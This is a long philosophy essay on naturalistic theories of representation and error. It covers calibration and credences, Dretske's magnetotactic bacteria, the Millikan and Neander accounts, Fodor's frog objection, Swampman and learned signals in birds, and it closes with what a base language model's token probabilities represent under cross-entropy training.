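The objection holds even if no person does the relabelling. The expected Brier score is lowest when each mark equals the true frequency, so a program that gradually adjusts the marks to reduce the score will end up with calibrated ones, even if nobody has worked out a frequency. The loss used to train language models also rewards probabilities that match frequencies. A user can relabel a trained model's probabilities too, by changing the sampling temperature. So when someone says that a model became calibrated "by itself", training may have relabelled its probabilities, as the barometer's owner relabelled the marks using her notebook.

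Defenders of credences can reply that relabelling has limits. Suppose a system marks 100 of its answers "70%". Fifty are about history, and 45 of those are right. The other 50 are about chemistry, and 25 of those are right. The mark is calibrated overall, since 70 of the 100 answers are right, but it is too low for history and too high for chemistry. Engineers could fix this with a separate table for each subject, but they would need past results in every subject. If answers marked "70%" were also right about 70% of the time in law, music and many other subjects for which nobody had made a table, that would be much harder to explain as relabelling.

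In the notation of the proof, let D be the subject. For one set of labels to be calibrated in every subject, we need

P(Y = 1 | R = r, D = d) = f(r) for every reading r and every subject d in which r occurs.

Relabelling can't guarantee this, because the reading itself must have the same relation to correctness in every subject. The barometer's reading related differently to rain in the two towns, so no single pair of marks would have suited both. The subjects must also differ in difficulty, and the system must use a range of percentages, because if the system were right 70% of the time in every subject, a card marked "70%" would also pass the test.

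Calibration of this kind therefore suggests that some internal state of the system, and not only its labels, carries information about whether an answer is right, and does so in much the same way across subjects. But a state could do this without being a credence. A thermometer has no beliefs, but a good one gives the right temperature for soups and baths that its maker never saw, because the same physical laws hold in all of them. Likewise, right answers might differ from wrong ones in some general way that a system could detect, such as how consistently its sources agree.

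The argument from calibration to credence is an inference to the best explanation. Keeling and Street consider a similar argument, that a model's degrees of confidence best explain its ability to navigate an environment described in text. They compare it to an argument in the philosophy of science, that it would be a miracle if our theories predicted so well without being at least roughly true. They conclude that the inference from success to degrees of confidence is premature, because the model might succeed by registering statistical patterns in language. Similarly, calibration across subjects rules out the explanation that someone made a table for each subject, but it leaves open whether the remaining explanation must include credences.

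How a system uses a state would help to decide whether that state is a belief. If we swap the barometer's two marks, it will rise and fall exactly as before, whereas we expect a person whose confidence in rain drops from 70% to 10% to act differently. If we can change a number without changing anything else the system does, the number is only a label, however well it matches the frequencies.

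## Magnetic bacteria: functions without a designer

Some bacteria that live in water and mud contain chains of tiny magnetic crystals, called magnetosomes, which turn the cell to line up with the earth's magnetic field. In the Northern Hemisphere, the field slopes down towards the north, so a bacterium that swims north along it also swims down, away from the oxygen near the surface. In the Southern Hemisphere, the field slopes down towards the south, and most of the bacteria there swim south. *Magnetic Navigation in Bacteria*, a December 1981 article in Scientific American, described the magnets as internal compasses that help the cells reach the mud.

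Dretske made these bacteria famous among philosophers in his 1986 paper "Misrepresentation". A northern bacterium swims up into water with enough oxygen to kill it if someone reverses the field with a bar magnet or moves the bacterium to the Southern Hemisphere. This looks like an error, as when a fuel gauge points to F because the tank is full of water, but nobody gave the bacterium's own magnets a function. Dretske was looking for "nature's way of making a mistake" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), and these bacteria seemed to be an example.

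### What biologists have found since

In real bacteria, the magnets set only the line along which a cell swims. Its direction along that line depends on how it rotates its flagella, the filaments that propel it. According to *Magneto-Chemotaxis in Sediment*, this rotation depends mainly on chemical conditions such as the oxygen level. The magnets help because a cell has less to explore along one line than in three dimensions.

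Many of these bacteria also need a little oxygen. *Directional matching of swimming polarity provides a competitive advantage during bacterial magneto-aerotaxis* (Weigel and Pfeiffer, 2026) studies a species that gathers at 2 to 4 micromoles of oxygen per litre, compared with 216 where the water meets the air. It describes earlier experiments in which cells without oxygen swam towards the "wrong" magnetic pole, then turned round as soon as they got oxygen. So a northern cell swims north only when it has too much oxygen. It can still swim the wrong way, because if a bar magnet has reversed the field, swimming "north" takes it to water with even more oxygen.

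To measure how much this matters, Weigel and Pfeiffer grew bacteria in tubes with more oxygen at the top than at the bottom. They exposed some tubes to a magnetic field like the Northern Hemisphere's and others to one like the Southern Hemisphere's. After about ten generations, most cells in each tube swam the right way for their field. They then moved samples to thin glass capillaries and estimated how many cells had found the right oxygen level from the brightness of the band where cells gathered. In a northern field, the band from the southern culture was 75% dimmer than the band from the northern one. In a southern field, the northern culture did about 70% worse than the southern one.

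Mutants with no magnets did about as well as the cells that matched their field, and better than the mismatched ones. The experiment shows that having magnets that point the wrong way is harmful, but not that having magnets is better than having none. Weigel and Pfeiffer suggest that the benefit may be greater in natural mud, where cells have less room to move. Cells in mud line up with the field only weakly, by about 1%, although *Magnetotactic advantage in stable sediment by long-term observations of magnetotactic bacteria* cites evidence that this is enough. *Flagella and Swimming Behavior of Marine Magnetotactic Bacteria*, a 2020 review, still calls guiding cells downwards a "hypothetical" function of the magnets.

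A change of hemisphere also harms a population less than a single cell. When researchers kept mud samples in a reversed field, the populations switched direction within weeks, perhaps because a few cells had faced the other way all along and now had the most offspring. Such cells occur in nature too. *Magnetic Misfits* (Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, 2006) reported a bacterium in New England that swims south when there is a lot of oxygen.

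### How selection gives the magnets a job

Suppose the usual hypothesis is right, and some ancestors of today's northern bacteria had magnets while others did not. Those with magnets more often reached low-oxygen water, so they had more offspring, which inherited the magnets. Today's bacteria have magnets because magnets took their ancestors to such water. According to the selected-function account, taking cells there is therefore the magnets' function, although nobody intended it.

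The philosopher Larry Wright gave an early version of this account in the 1970s. He proposed that the function of X is Z when Z is a result of X's being there, and X is there because it does Z. But suppose a man grips an electrified pole and the current keeps him from letting go. The current through his body results from his grip and explains why he is still gripping, so Wright's formula implies that the function of his grip is to conduct electricity. Wright's first condition also makes malfunction hard to explain, since a broken part no longer produces Z.

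Later versions avoid these problems by appealing to selection among earlier things of the same type. In 1991, Karen Neander defined the function of an organism's part as whatever parts of that type did that helped the organism's ancestors survive and reproduce, and so caused selection of the genes behind the part. A bacterium with defective magnets has the same ancestors as its neighbours, so its magnets have the same function but fail to perform it. This is a standard in the sense that a heart can be normal or abnormal. It doesn't imply that anyone *ought* to do anything, so defenders of the account don't think they are deriving values from facts.

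A trait can also lose a function. A penguin's flippers are no longer for flying, although its ancestors' forelimbs were, so some philosophers define a trait's function by recent selection only. Suppose that a northern population of bacteria has lived in the south for some generations, and most of its cells now swim south. If the function was to take cells north, it has changed, but if it was to take them to water with less oxygen, it has stayed the same. So we need to know how to describe the function before we can say whether or when it changed.

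### North, or less oxygen?

Dretske raised this difficulty himself, and Feser reports that Dretske thought it more serious than the problem of thoughts that serve no biological need. To give the magnets the function of *indicating* something, we have to say what they indicate, and there are at least three candidates. The table shows, for each candidate, whether the magnets point a northern cell with too much oxygen in the correct direction.

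| Situation | Content: north in the field around the cell | Content: the earth's magnetic north | Content: water with less oxygen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal cell at home | correct | correct | correct |
| Defective magnets point the cell sideways | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect |
| Bar magnet reverses the field | correct | incorrect | incorrect |
| Someone moves the cell to the Southern Hemisphere | correct | correct | incorrect |

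The field around the cell is the proximal candidate and the water is the distal one. If the state is about the field around the cell, then the bar magnet produces no error, even though the cell swims somewhere bad for it. Selection doesn't seem to settle which candidate is right. Ancestors reached the right water by following the earth's field, and followed the earth's field by lining up with the field around them. Each cell that benefited did all three, and each of the three helps to explain why it had offspring. With the fuel gauge, we could appeal to what drivers care about, but the bacterium has no user whose interests we could appeal to.

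The difficulty of assigning definite content to a bacterium's magnets also arose for a person who sees a dog by means of its image on the retina. A theory that fails for the bacterium may therefore fail for her as well, even though we might not mind if the magnets had no definite content.

### Several routes to one goal

Dretske first considered what would happen if the bacterium had another way of finding the right water, such as responding to dim light, since it is darker further down. An internal state that either cue could set off would not be about magnetic north, because it would also occur without any magnetic cue. But it could still be about a disjunction of proximal conditions, north-or-dim-light, and a few more cues would only make the disjunction longer. The species in Weigel and Pfeiffer's experiments does respond to more than magnetism. When they switched on a blue light, the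 band of cells moved more than a tenth of a millimetre towards the surface, and mutants without magnets did the same.

Dretske therefore required an animal to be able to learn new cues for the same distal thing, without any fixed limit. The set of proximal cues would then change over time, while the distal thing would stay the same. He concluded that only creatures that learn can have states with determinate content, which excludes the magnetic bacteria he had used as an example.

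This learning requirement is hard to accept because much of perception seems to be innate. Dretske appears to have dropped it as a general condition by 1988. It is also unclear whether the requirement works. At any given moment the animal has learned only a limited number of routes, so a critic can say that its state is about the disjunction of those. *Naturalizing Semantics* argues that Dretske's appeal to learning does not secure the possibility of misrepresentation.

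### What the user of a signal needs

Ruth Millikan looks at what happens after a signal. She thinks that every representation passes from a *producer* to a *consumer*, and that selection or learning has fitted the two to each other. When a beaver senses danger, it slaps its tail on the water, and the beavers nearby dive. Diving helped beavers in the past when there was danger and wasted their energy when there wasn't, so a splash means that there is danger at that place and time. *Teleosemantics* applies the same approach to monkeys, which run into trees at one alarm call and look up at another. The first call means *leopard* and the second means *eagle* because these responses help the monkeys survive those predators.

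To find a signal's content, we look at the past occasions when the consumer's response helped to preserve creatures of its kind, and ask what the signal had to correspond to for the response to help in the usual way. In the bacterium, the flagella are the consumer. Swimming where the magnets pointed helped the bacterium's ancestors because there was less oxygen in that direction. On this account the content is distal (the direction of less oxygen), and both the bar magnet and the change of hemisphere produce errors.

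The signal need not be reliable. Suppose a dive saves a beaver 100 units of energy when the danger is real and wastes 1 unit when it is not. If only one splash in 50 is a response to danger, beavers that always dive gain 100 units over 50 splashes and lose 49. Selection would favour diving, and the splash would still mean danger, although 49 splashes in 50 would be false. Likewise, the hawk call means *hawk* even though it mostly followed falling leaves, because hiding from leaves never helped a bird.

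In Dretske's strict sense of information, the direction of the magnets carries no information about oxygen, since the connection holds in one hemisphere and fails in the other. Chediak (2014), in *Representação e contexto*, agrees with Millikan that animals need only information that holds locally, and points out that Dretske later allowed for indicators reliable only in an animal's natural habitat. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, went further and argued that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function had failed to yield representation.

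### What a system responds to

Neander looks at what causes the state. Sensory systems have the function of responding to certain things, that is, of going into a certain state because of them. If selection favoured a visual system because it went into a particular state when something red was in front of it, then that state represents red. Light from the red thing also causes the state, so Neander adds a condition to exclude the light from the content. The system responds to the light as a means of responding to the red thing, and not the other way round, so the content is the red thing.

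Neander meant this as an account of perception, but it can also be applied to the bacterium. Low oxygen further down doesn't turn the magnets, so they can't have the function of responding to it. They do respond to the earth's field, through the field around the cell. The content would then be the earth's magnetic north, so the bar magnet causes an error but moving the bacterium to the other hemisphere doesn't.

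Other philosophers keep Neander's focus on input but don't require that the thing represented cause the state. According to Collier's *Seeing Past Causes*, they think a state represents F when it has the function of *covarying* with F. In the northern hemisphere, the magnets' direction covaries with the direction of low-oxygen water, so it could again represent that direction. But it also covaries with the earth's magnetic field, so we still need a way to choose between the two.

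### The frog

When a frog sees something suitably small, dark and moving, a state in its brain makes it dart out its tongue. The target is usually a fly, but it could be a pellet on a string. On Millikan's account, the state means that there is food there, because its consumer is the frog's prey-catching system, and snapping helped ancestral frogs when it got them food. On Neander's account, the state means that something small, dark and moving is there, because the frog's eyes and brain don't respond to food value, so selection can't have favoured them for responding to it. On Dretske's 1986 account, the state has no determinate content if the frog has no other way of detecting prey and can't learn one.

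The accounts disagree about the pellet and also about an injured frog. Frogs with certain kinds of brain damage snap at all sorts of things, including an experimenter's hand. If one snaps at a large, pale slug, it gets a meal, but the slug is not small and dark.

| The frog snaps at | Millikan: "food there" | Neander: "small, dark, moving thing there" | Dretske (1986): frog with one fixed route |
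|---|---|---|---|
| A fly | correct | correct | correct |
| A moving pellet | incorrect | correct | unsettled |
| A large, pale slug (injured frog) | correct | incorrect | unsettled |
| An experimenter's hand (injured frog) | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect |

All three count the snap at the hand as an error, as they would the sideways swim of a bacterium with defective magnets. So selection can make error possible without a designer, even if it doesn't fully determine the content. But the errors everyone agrees on come from damage. Healthy frogs snap at pellets, and it is much harder to say whether that is a mistake.

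Critics think Millikan's theory can make contents absurdly specific. A frog gains nothing from eating a fly that carries a deadly infection, or from snapping at one while a crow stands nearby, so perhaps the frog's visual state means "uninfected food there, and no crow". Millikan replies that the frog's visual system can't have the function of producing states that match such a condition, because nothing that reaches its eyes carries information about infections or crows. This reply is less convincing if information can be merely statistical. Suppose 80% of small, dark, moving things are edible and 76% are both edible and uninfected, compared with 5% and 4% of everything else. Seeing a small, dark, moving thing then raises the probability of uninfected food as well as of food.

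Paul Pietroski raises a different worry with his story of the kimu, imaginary animals that enjoy seeing red. Every morning they climb a hill to look at something red, which happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley. Selection favoured their response to red only because it kept them away from the snorf. Millikan's account therefore implies that the state red produces in them means "no snorf here", even if no living kimu could recognise a snorf. Pietroski objects that the kimu would happily join a crowd of snorf to get to a red flag. Millikan accepts the implication, and Carolyn Price defends it by arguing that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing something red. On Neander's account, the kimu represent red.

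Neander's account also fits better with the science of vision, where researchers usually explain how an animal detects an object's visible features before they consider what the object is good for. But it is harder to extend to thoughts about things that can't cause them, such as thoughts about tomorrow.

### Fodor's objection and the replies

Jerry Fodor used the frog to argue that selection can't determine content at all. In a pond where all flies are small, dark, moving things and nothing else is, a frog that catches 100 flies also catches 100 small, dark, moving things. Snapping at either does the frog the same good, so we can describe the function either way. If the content depends on which description we prefer, we haven't explained it in natural terms.

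One reply is that selection is a causal process, and coextensive properties can have different effects. Suppose a sorting machine lets through only narrow coins, and all the narrow coins are silver and all the wide ones are copper. Only silver coins get through, but the machine selects them for their width, and their colour makes no difference. Likewise, being a member of the fly family does not in itself trigger a frog's visual system.

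This answers Fodor's objection about coextension, but not the disagreement between Neander and Millikan, because the prey's look and its food value both have effects. The look triggers the frog's snap, and the food value keeps the frog alive. Neander illustrated the general problem with antelopes whose altered haemoglobin took up more oxygen, which let them graze higher up, which improved their diet and so their survival. Selection favoured the haemoglobin for this whole chain of effects. It would likewise favour the frog's snap for its whole chain of effects even if the look and the food value often occurred separately, so the problem doesn't depend on Fodor's unusual pond.

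We therefore need a further reason to pick one link in the chain. Neander appeals to what explains an animal's perceptual abilities, and Price to what makes sense of its behaviour. Other philosophers combine the links. Nicholas Agar, for example, says that the frog represents small, dark, moving *food*. Others choose the natural kind that connects the links, such as flies. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* reports a consensus that no proposal so far is convincing.

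Bergman suggests accepting the indeterminacy, which he compares to vagueness. There may be no exact number of hairs at which a man becomes bald, but some men are clearly bald. Similarly, there may be no fact about whether a frog's state means "food" or "small, dark thing", although it clearly doesn't mean "hand". This seems reasonable for frogs. People can think about food without thinking about small, dark things, and Bergman argues that the indeterminacy need not extend to human beliefs. Defenders of selected functions still have to explain what makes those beliefs more determinate.

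### Must content depend on history?

Accounts that base meaning on selected functions have trouble with errors that never vary. The nurse's thermometer that always read 2 degrees high was wrong because people had already decided what "°C" meant. Suppose instead that an animal evolved an internal state that always occurred at 37°C and helped it survive at that temperature. On an account based on the state's history, it would mean 37°C, and no other standard would allow it to mean 39°C and be wrong. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, thinks this is a serious problem because our experience of colour might be wrong in this way. Perhaps nothing has the colours that things appear to have.

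Donald Davidson's Swampman thought experiment is a better-known challenge. In it, particles collide by chance and form an exact physical copy of Davidson. The copy talks as he does, and his friends can't tell the difference. But it has no ancestors and has learned nothing, so its states have no selected functions. On these accounts, they therefore have no content, which most people find hard to believe.

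Millikan and Neander reply that our intuitions about such a case may be mistaken. In 1700, people could easily imagine water that wasn't H₂O, but there could be no such thing. David Papineau holds that his theory is only about what content is in the actual world, so it doesn't matter whether Swampman would have content. One objection to Papineau is that if something could have content without a history of selection, then content isn't just a matter of selection.

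We could also define functions without appealing to history. Bence Nanay suggests, roughly, that a trait has the function of doing whatever *would* contribute to the organism's fitness. A bacterium formed by chance could then misrepresent the direction of low-oxygen water, because pointing the right way would help it survive. Critics have attacked this account heavily, and it doesn't obviously settle whether the magnets indicate north or less oxygen, since pointing north and pointing toward less oxygen would help a northern bacterium equally.

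Tyler Burge has the opposite worry, that standard accounts based on selected functions imply that too many systems have representations. Nicholas Shea tries to exclude the simplest systems by requiring, among other things, that a system produce its outcome in response to a range of inputs. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes doesn't meet this requirement. Dretske's simplified bacterium, which responds only to magnetism, wouldn't either, but the real one also responds to oxygen and light and might. Some critics think Shea's requirements are still too weak. A plant that closed its flowers in response to both temperature and light would meet the requirement for a range of inputs.

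## A learned warning signal: functions acquired in a lifetime

If a bacterium's magnets have a function, it comes from what happened to the bacterium's ancestors, but a bird can acquire a new warning signal from a few bad meals. Monarch butterflies store a foul-tasting substance from the plants they eat, and a bird that has eaten one soon learns to avoid monarchs. It then avoids viceroy butterflies too, because they look like monarchs. *Building Belief* (Stich 1990) takes this example from Dretske, and in it viceroys are harmless to the bird. Biologists have since found that some viceroys also taste bad to birds, but the example works with any harmless lookalike.

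When the bird turns away from a viceroy, it seems to be making a mistake. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske argued that the bird's own learning sets the standard it fails to meet. No designer set that standard, and evolution need not have set it either, since the bird's ancestors may never have met a monarch.

### How learning gives a state a job

Let F be the presence of a monarch, C a state in the bird's brain that occurs when it sees one, and M the movement of turning away. Suppose there are no viceroys nearby. C then indicates F even before the bird has tasted a monarch, because the bird would not be in state C unless a monarch were there. But C does not yet have a function or cause M.

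Then the bird eats a monarch and feels sick. The sickness depends on both what is in front of the bird and what the bird does, since looking at the monarch or eating a moth would have done no harm. After one or more such meals, C starts to cause M because C indicates monarchs. Other states, such as one that registers sunshine, also occur during these meals, but learning doesn't connect them to M because they occur just as often during good meals. According to Dretske, this learning gives C the function of indicating monarchs, so C represents them. If a viceroy later sets off C, then C misrepresents it as a monarch.

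The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal to count a process as selection if it retains some things and not others, even if nothing reproduces. Learning within a single brain would then count as selection, and gradient descent, the procedure that trains language models, might too.

*Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (Lockery and Stich, 1989) compared Dretske's account with what neuroscientists knew about conditioning. Researchers had found brain states that vary with particular stimuli, which could serve as C, and places in the brain and spinal cord where stimulation produces a twitch or a blink, which could serve as M. They knew much less about how an animal connects the two when a reward depends on its own behaviour, though they knew more about Pavlov's kind of learning, in which food follows a bell whatever the dog does. Lockery and Stich concluded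 that Dretske's sketch fitted the evidence quite well.

### Why the state might be a belief

Dretske thought that C was a belief, or at least a first form of one. He took from Frank Ramsey and David Armstrong the idea that beliefs are maps "by means of which we steer". He wanted to show that the content of a belief makes a difference to the movements it causes. Having content and causing movements isn't enough for this. The photograph that covers a hole in the wall has content, but what it shows makes no difference to how well it covers the hole.

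Dretske distinguished between triggering and structuring causes. Lockery and Stich illustrate the distinction with a thermostat that opens a friend's garage door on a warm day. The rising temperature bends a metal strip, which closes a circuit and starts the motor. This triggering cause explains why the door opened when it did, but not why the friend connected the thermostat to the door rather than to the furnace. Perhaps he had found that opening the door cooled the house, in which case that discovery is part of the structuring cause.

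Seeing a monarch triggers C in the bird, and C makes the bird turn away. The structuring cause explains why C has this effect instead of making the bird attack. Dretske held that this cause is the fact that C indicates monarchs.

The driver steers the car, not the fuel gauge's needle. The strip in an ordinary thermostat is a closer comparison. It controls the furnace, and an engineer gave it that control because it indicates temperature. But this explanation depends on the engineer's beliefs about the strip, whereas the bird can learn without anyone having beliefs about C. The bacterium's magnets also steer it without anyone's help, but the bacterium inherits the connection between the magnets and its movements. So even after Dretske stopped requiring learning for representation in general, he still required it for belief.

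If C is a belief, it is a very limited one, because it leads to only one movement. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge might get a beer, offer one to a guest or hide them all. Richardson notes that Dretske thought such states might need connections to one another before they counted as full beliefs. Lockery and Stich conclude that Dretske found a kind of representation that is useful in animal psychology but is a poor model of human belief.

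The account also leaves out degrees of belief. Suppose C were stronger when the bird got a clearer view of a monarch, and a stronger C made the bird turn away sooner. C would then look more like a degree of belief, but its strength might represent how close the butterfly is rather than how likely it is to be a monarch.

### When does learning end?

Dretske's 1981 account had relied on a learning period that fixes the content of an internal structure, after which error becomes possible. In his précis of the account, he describes teaching a child what a bird is by showing her birds and other things and correcting her answers. Once she can pick out birds reliably, a structure in her head has acquired the role of carrying the information that something is a bird. If she later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the structure occurs without carrying that information, and she has a false belief.

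Jerry Fodor objected that there is no principled line between training and what follows. Suppose our bird eats a monarch on Monday and another on Tuesday, and sees its first viceroy on Wednesday. If training ended on Tuesday, the bird is mistaken about the viceroy. But a viceroy would also have set off C on Tuesday. If one had appeared then, C would have carried only the information that there was a monarch or a viceroy, and it would have been correct on Wednesday, even if nothing else about the bird had been different. It seems arbitrary for the content to depend on when the viceroy arrived. Dretske also wrote that the child's concept may be refined "as time goes by", which makes it even harder to say when her training ends.

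Dretske did have a way to narrow down what a child has learned. All the water in her lessons contains oxygen atoms, so we might ask why she learns to recognise water and not oxygen. Dretske proposed testing her with rust or air, which contain oxygen but which she doesn't call water. But the trained bird, when tested with a viceroy, turns away from it. If what sets off a state after training shows what the state is about, then C is about both monarchs and viceroys, and the child's concept of a bird includes the aeroplane. The test rules out oxygen as the content of her concept of water, but it also implies that she isn't mistaken when she calls the aeroplane a bird.

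The 1988 account improves on this by counting only the past events that explain why C now causes M. The meals on Monday and Tuesday help explain this, but Wednesday's viceroy doesn't, because the bird never tasted it. So we don't need to choose a date when training ended. This works best for a bird that stops eating orange butterflies altogether. A bird that still sometimes tries one keeps learning, since bad meals strengthen the connection between C and M and good ones weaken it. If some of the butterflies it tries are viceroys, they become part of the history that is supposed to fix the content.

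### Stich's charge of vagueness

Stich imagines a species of bird that lives across a state. Monarchs are common everywhere, but viceroys are common at one end and gradually decline to none at the other. At the end with no viceroys, C indicates monarchs. Where both kinds are common, it indicates only that there is a monarch *or* a viceroy. Stich sees no principled way to say where the change happens. If a bird in the middle avoids one of the rare viceroys, there may be no fact about whether it has made a mistake.

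According to Richardson, Dretske replied that the only principled standard for indication is perfect reliability, so C indicates monarchs only where there are no viceroys. Richardson objects that a strong wind could carry a viceroy there. If Dretske says we may neglect such a small chance, he needs to say how small a chance must be to be neglected, and a threshold of one in 90,000 seems as arbitrary as one in 50. Dretske admitted that he had no principled answer, but said that similar problems arise in many areas of philosophy.

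Vagueness by itself may not be a serious problem, but requiring perfect reliability has the stranger result that the more lookalikes there are while a bird is learning, the fewer mistakes it can make. A bird that learned among monarchs alone is wrong every time it avoids a viceroy, but one that learned where viceroys were also common is never wrong about them, although it passes up the same harmless meals.

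Stich's other objection applies even when the correlations are perfect. In his version of a standard experiment, closing a switch turns on a light in a rat's box and connects a bar to a food dispenser. The rat learns to press the bar when the light is on. The state that controls its pressing indicates that the light is on, that someone has closed the switch, that the laboratory has electricity and that pressing the bar will produce food. Stich agrees that the state doesn't have the function of indicating electricity. But he sees no reason to say that its function is to indicate the light rather than the availability of food.

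He adds a more natural example, a dog named Fido whose owner, Clyde, beats him when drunk. Clyde also fumbles with the door lock when drunk, and Fido has learned to hide in the basement when he hears the sound. Suppose Clyde comes home sober one night but fumbles because his hands are cold. Fido's state is correct if it means that Clyde is fumbling with the lock, but incorrect if it means that Clyde is drunk or that Fido is about to be beaten.

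The bird's state might be about an orange-and-black wing pattern, a monarch or a foul taste. The same choice between proximal and distal content arose for the bacteria. If the state is about the pattern, the bird is right about viceroys too. Dretske's appeal to what C indicates doesn't settle which of the three the state is about, because C indicates all of them where there are no lookalikes. Each also helps to explain the learning. The bird would not have learned to turn away if monarchs had tasted good, or if it had been unable to see their markings.

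### Godfrey-Smith's argument

Peter Godfrey-Smith rejected Dretske's combination of correlation and function but thought its failure pointed towards a better theory. One difficulty is that a learned signal, like the beaver's splash, can be useful without being a reliable indicator.

Suppose that a bird gains 1 unit from eating a viceroy and loses 20 units from eating a monarch, and that 10% of the butterflies that set off C are monarchs. A bird that eats every butterfly that sets off C loses 1.1 units per butterfly on average, so it could learn to avoid them all, even though nine out of ten are harmless.

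In Dretske's strict sense, C indicates here only that there is a monarch or a viceroy. If its function is to indicate that, the bird makes no mistake when it avoids a viceroy, yet the account was meant to explain why this is a mistake.

In the weaker, statistical sense, C does carry information about monarchs, because a monarch is more likely than usual when C occurs. C could then have the function of indicating monarchs, and it would misrepresent the viceroys. But C also carries information about viceroys, which are nine times as likely as monarchs when C occurs. The reason to choose monarchs as the content is that the bird benefits from avoiding them. This is close to Millikan's account, in which content depends on what made a response successful. The correlation still helps to explain why the bird can benefit from relying on C, but it no longer determines what C represents.

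### Can past learning explain a present movement?

A bird turns away today because of its current nerve connections. Past meals shaped them, but the same connections would have the same effect if they had arisen in some other way. It is therefore hard to see how C's function, which depends on those meals, can help to cause the turn.

Dretske answers that the function helps to explain why C causes turning away rather than some other movement. Richardson recounts Dretske's example of a terrorist who connects a bomb to the ignition of a general's car. The general's turning the key explains why the car explodes at that moment, while the terrorist's earlier work explains why it explodes instead of starting. A past event can easily explain how something is organised now. But when we say that the bird turned away because it thought the butterfly was a monarch, we seem to be explaining the turn itself.

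It is also unclear whether indication explains the connection between C and M. Suppose a bird lives among both monarchs and viceroys but, by luck, the first three butterflies it eats are monarchs. It learns exactly what it would have learned in a place without viceroys, although C indicates monarchs only in that place. So perhaps the three bad meals explain the learning, and the general fact that C indicates monarchs doesn't. Dretske could reply that in the place without viceroys, all three meals were bad because of the general fact, not luck. This makes indication relevant, but only as a more distant cause.

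Baker (1991), in *Dretske on the explanatory role of belief*, argues that Dretske's account is circular. As Richardson presents the argument, Dretske is committed to saying both that C has its meaning because it acquired a role in causing M and that C acquired this role because of its meaning. If each fact depends on the other, neither can explain the other.

An obvious reply is that the bird's learning gives C this role because of what C *indicates*, before C has any meaning. This avoids the circularity, but C's meaning then cannot explain the role, because C had the role first. Richardson argues that anyone who gives this reply and still says that meaning explains behaviour is treating mere indication as meaning.

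Dretske suggested that the meaning C acquires at one stage could explain what happens at another. For example, a bird might first learn not to eat monarchs and later learn not to feed them to its chicks. Baker replied that this doesn't help if C has its meaning only because of its role in causing behaviour. There is also reason to doubt that C's earlier function would explain the later learning. If viceroys had replaced all the monarchs by the time the chicks hatched, the chicks would do well eating viceroys, and their parent would not learn the second lesson. What the parent learns depends on what happens to the chicks, not on the function C acquired earlier.

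Richardson accepts that Baker has found a real problem and tries to solve it with what he calls standby functions. A young nervous system keeps the connections that experience activates and loses many of the others. He infers from this that a state can acquire the function of indicating something before it controls any movement. For example, if tree frogs keep startling a sloth, the sloth might come to represent tree frogs even if it has no use for the information. If it later learned to do something when it saw a frog, the state would already have a meaning that could help explain the new behavior.

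This avoids the circle, but a state on standby doesn't steer anything, so it lacks the feature that was supposed to make the bird's state a belief. Stich's question also becomes harder to answer. The sloth's state has never led to success or failure, so we have even less evidence about whether it is about frogs, green things or sudden movements.

### A copy without a past

Suppose an exact copy of the trained bird forms by chance, as Swampman did. When the copy sees a monarch, it goes into state C and turns away. Where there are no lookalikes, its C indicates monarchs. But the copy has no ancestors and has never tasted a butterfly, so its C has no function and represents nothing, and the copy isn't making a mistake when it avoids a viceroy.

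If the copy eats a bitter beetle tomorrow and learns to avoid such beetles, the state that makes it avoid them gets a function in the ordinary way. But because the copy already avoids monarchs, it may never eat one. It could then spend its whole life without a belief about monarchs, even though it treats them exactly as the original does, and the original has such a belief.

*Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey of colleagues who favour naturalistic theories of the mind. Swampman was their most important reason for not accepting theories based on function.

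Defenders of these theories accept that a physiologist would find no difference between the two birds, and that the same causes trigger their movements. They also accept that physically identical creatures can have states with different contents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that many other philosophers agree, since what a thought refers to may depend on the thinker's surroundings or past.

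They deny that the copy's behaviour shows that it has beliefs. They extend their comparison with water to beliefs, and hold that being able to recognise a belief doesn't make us experts on its nature. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* adds that we can usually trust something that looks and quacks like a duck to be a duck only because it is so unlikely that anything else would. In the thought experiment, we imagine that the unlikely thing has happened. The essay also notes that the copy's resemblance to a person is less persuasive if the copy appears on a planet where nobody speaks its language or there is no culture at all.

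These replies may weaken our confidence that the copy has beliefs, but they don't show how the original's beliefs help to cause its movements. Both birds turn away from a monarch in the same way and from the same immediate causes, although only one of them has a belief about it. Dretske can still explain their wiring differently, because one bird learned and the other is an accident. That is enough if beliefs only have to explain how an animal came to be wired as it is, but if they have to explain the turn itself, it is hard to see why the copy's C should not count as a belief too.

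Richardson, like Nanay, prefers to define functions without appealing to history. He asks us to imagine the first bird to fly with feathers that had previously only kept birds warm. We would naturally say that its feathers already have the function of making flight possible. On such a view, the copy's C could have a function from the start because it protects the copy from foul meals, but C would not owe that function to anything the copy had learned.

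## A base language model: what token probabilities are about

If learning from a few bad meals can give a state in a bird's brain a function, training on trillions of words might do the same for states in a base language model. But the bird suffers for eating the wrong butterfly, whereas training penalises the model only for giving too little probability to the word a writer used. The model's probabilities may therefore be only about text.

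Suppose the words "The capital of Australia is" occur many times in the training text, followed by "Canberra", the correct answer, in 80% of cases and by "Sydney" in the other 20%. (We can treat each name as a single token.) A base model that has learned this text well will give "Canberra" a probability of about 0.8. The question is what, if anything, that number is about.

### What the loss rewards

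The loss on a token is −log₂ q, where q is the probability the model gave the token that came next. A model that gives "Canberra" 0.8 and "Sydney" 0.2 has a loss of 0.32 bits when "Canberra" comes next and 2.32 bits when "Sydney" does. If "Canberra" comes next 80% of the time and "Sydney" 20%, its average loss is 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32 ≈ 0.72 bits.

In general, let p(x) be the share of cases in which token x comes next, and let q(x) be the model's probability for it. The expected loss is the cross-entropy,

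H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) log₂ q(x).

Since log₂ q(x) = log₂ p(x) − log₂ [p(x) / q(x)], we can split this into two parts:

H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x) + Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x) / q(x)].

The first term is the entropy of the text, which measures how unpredictable the next token is and does not depend on the model. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the text's proportions.

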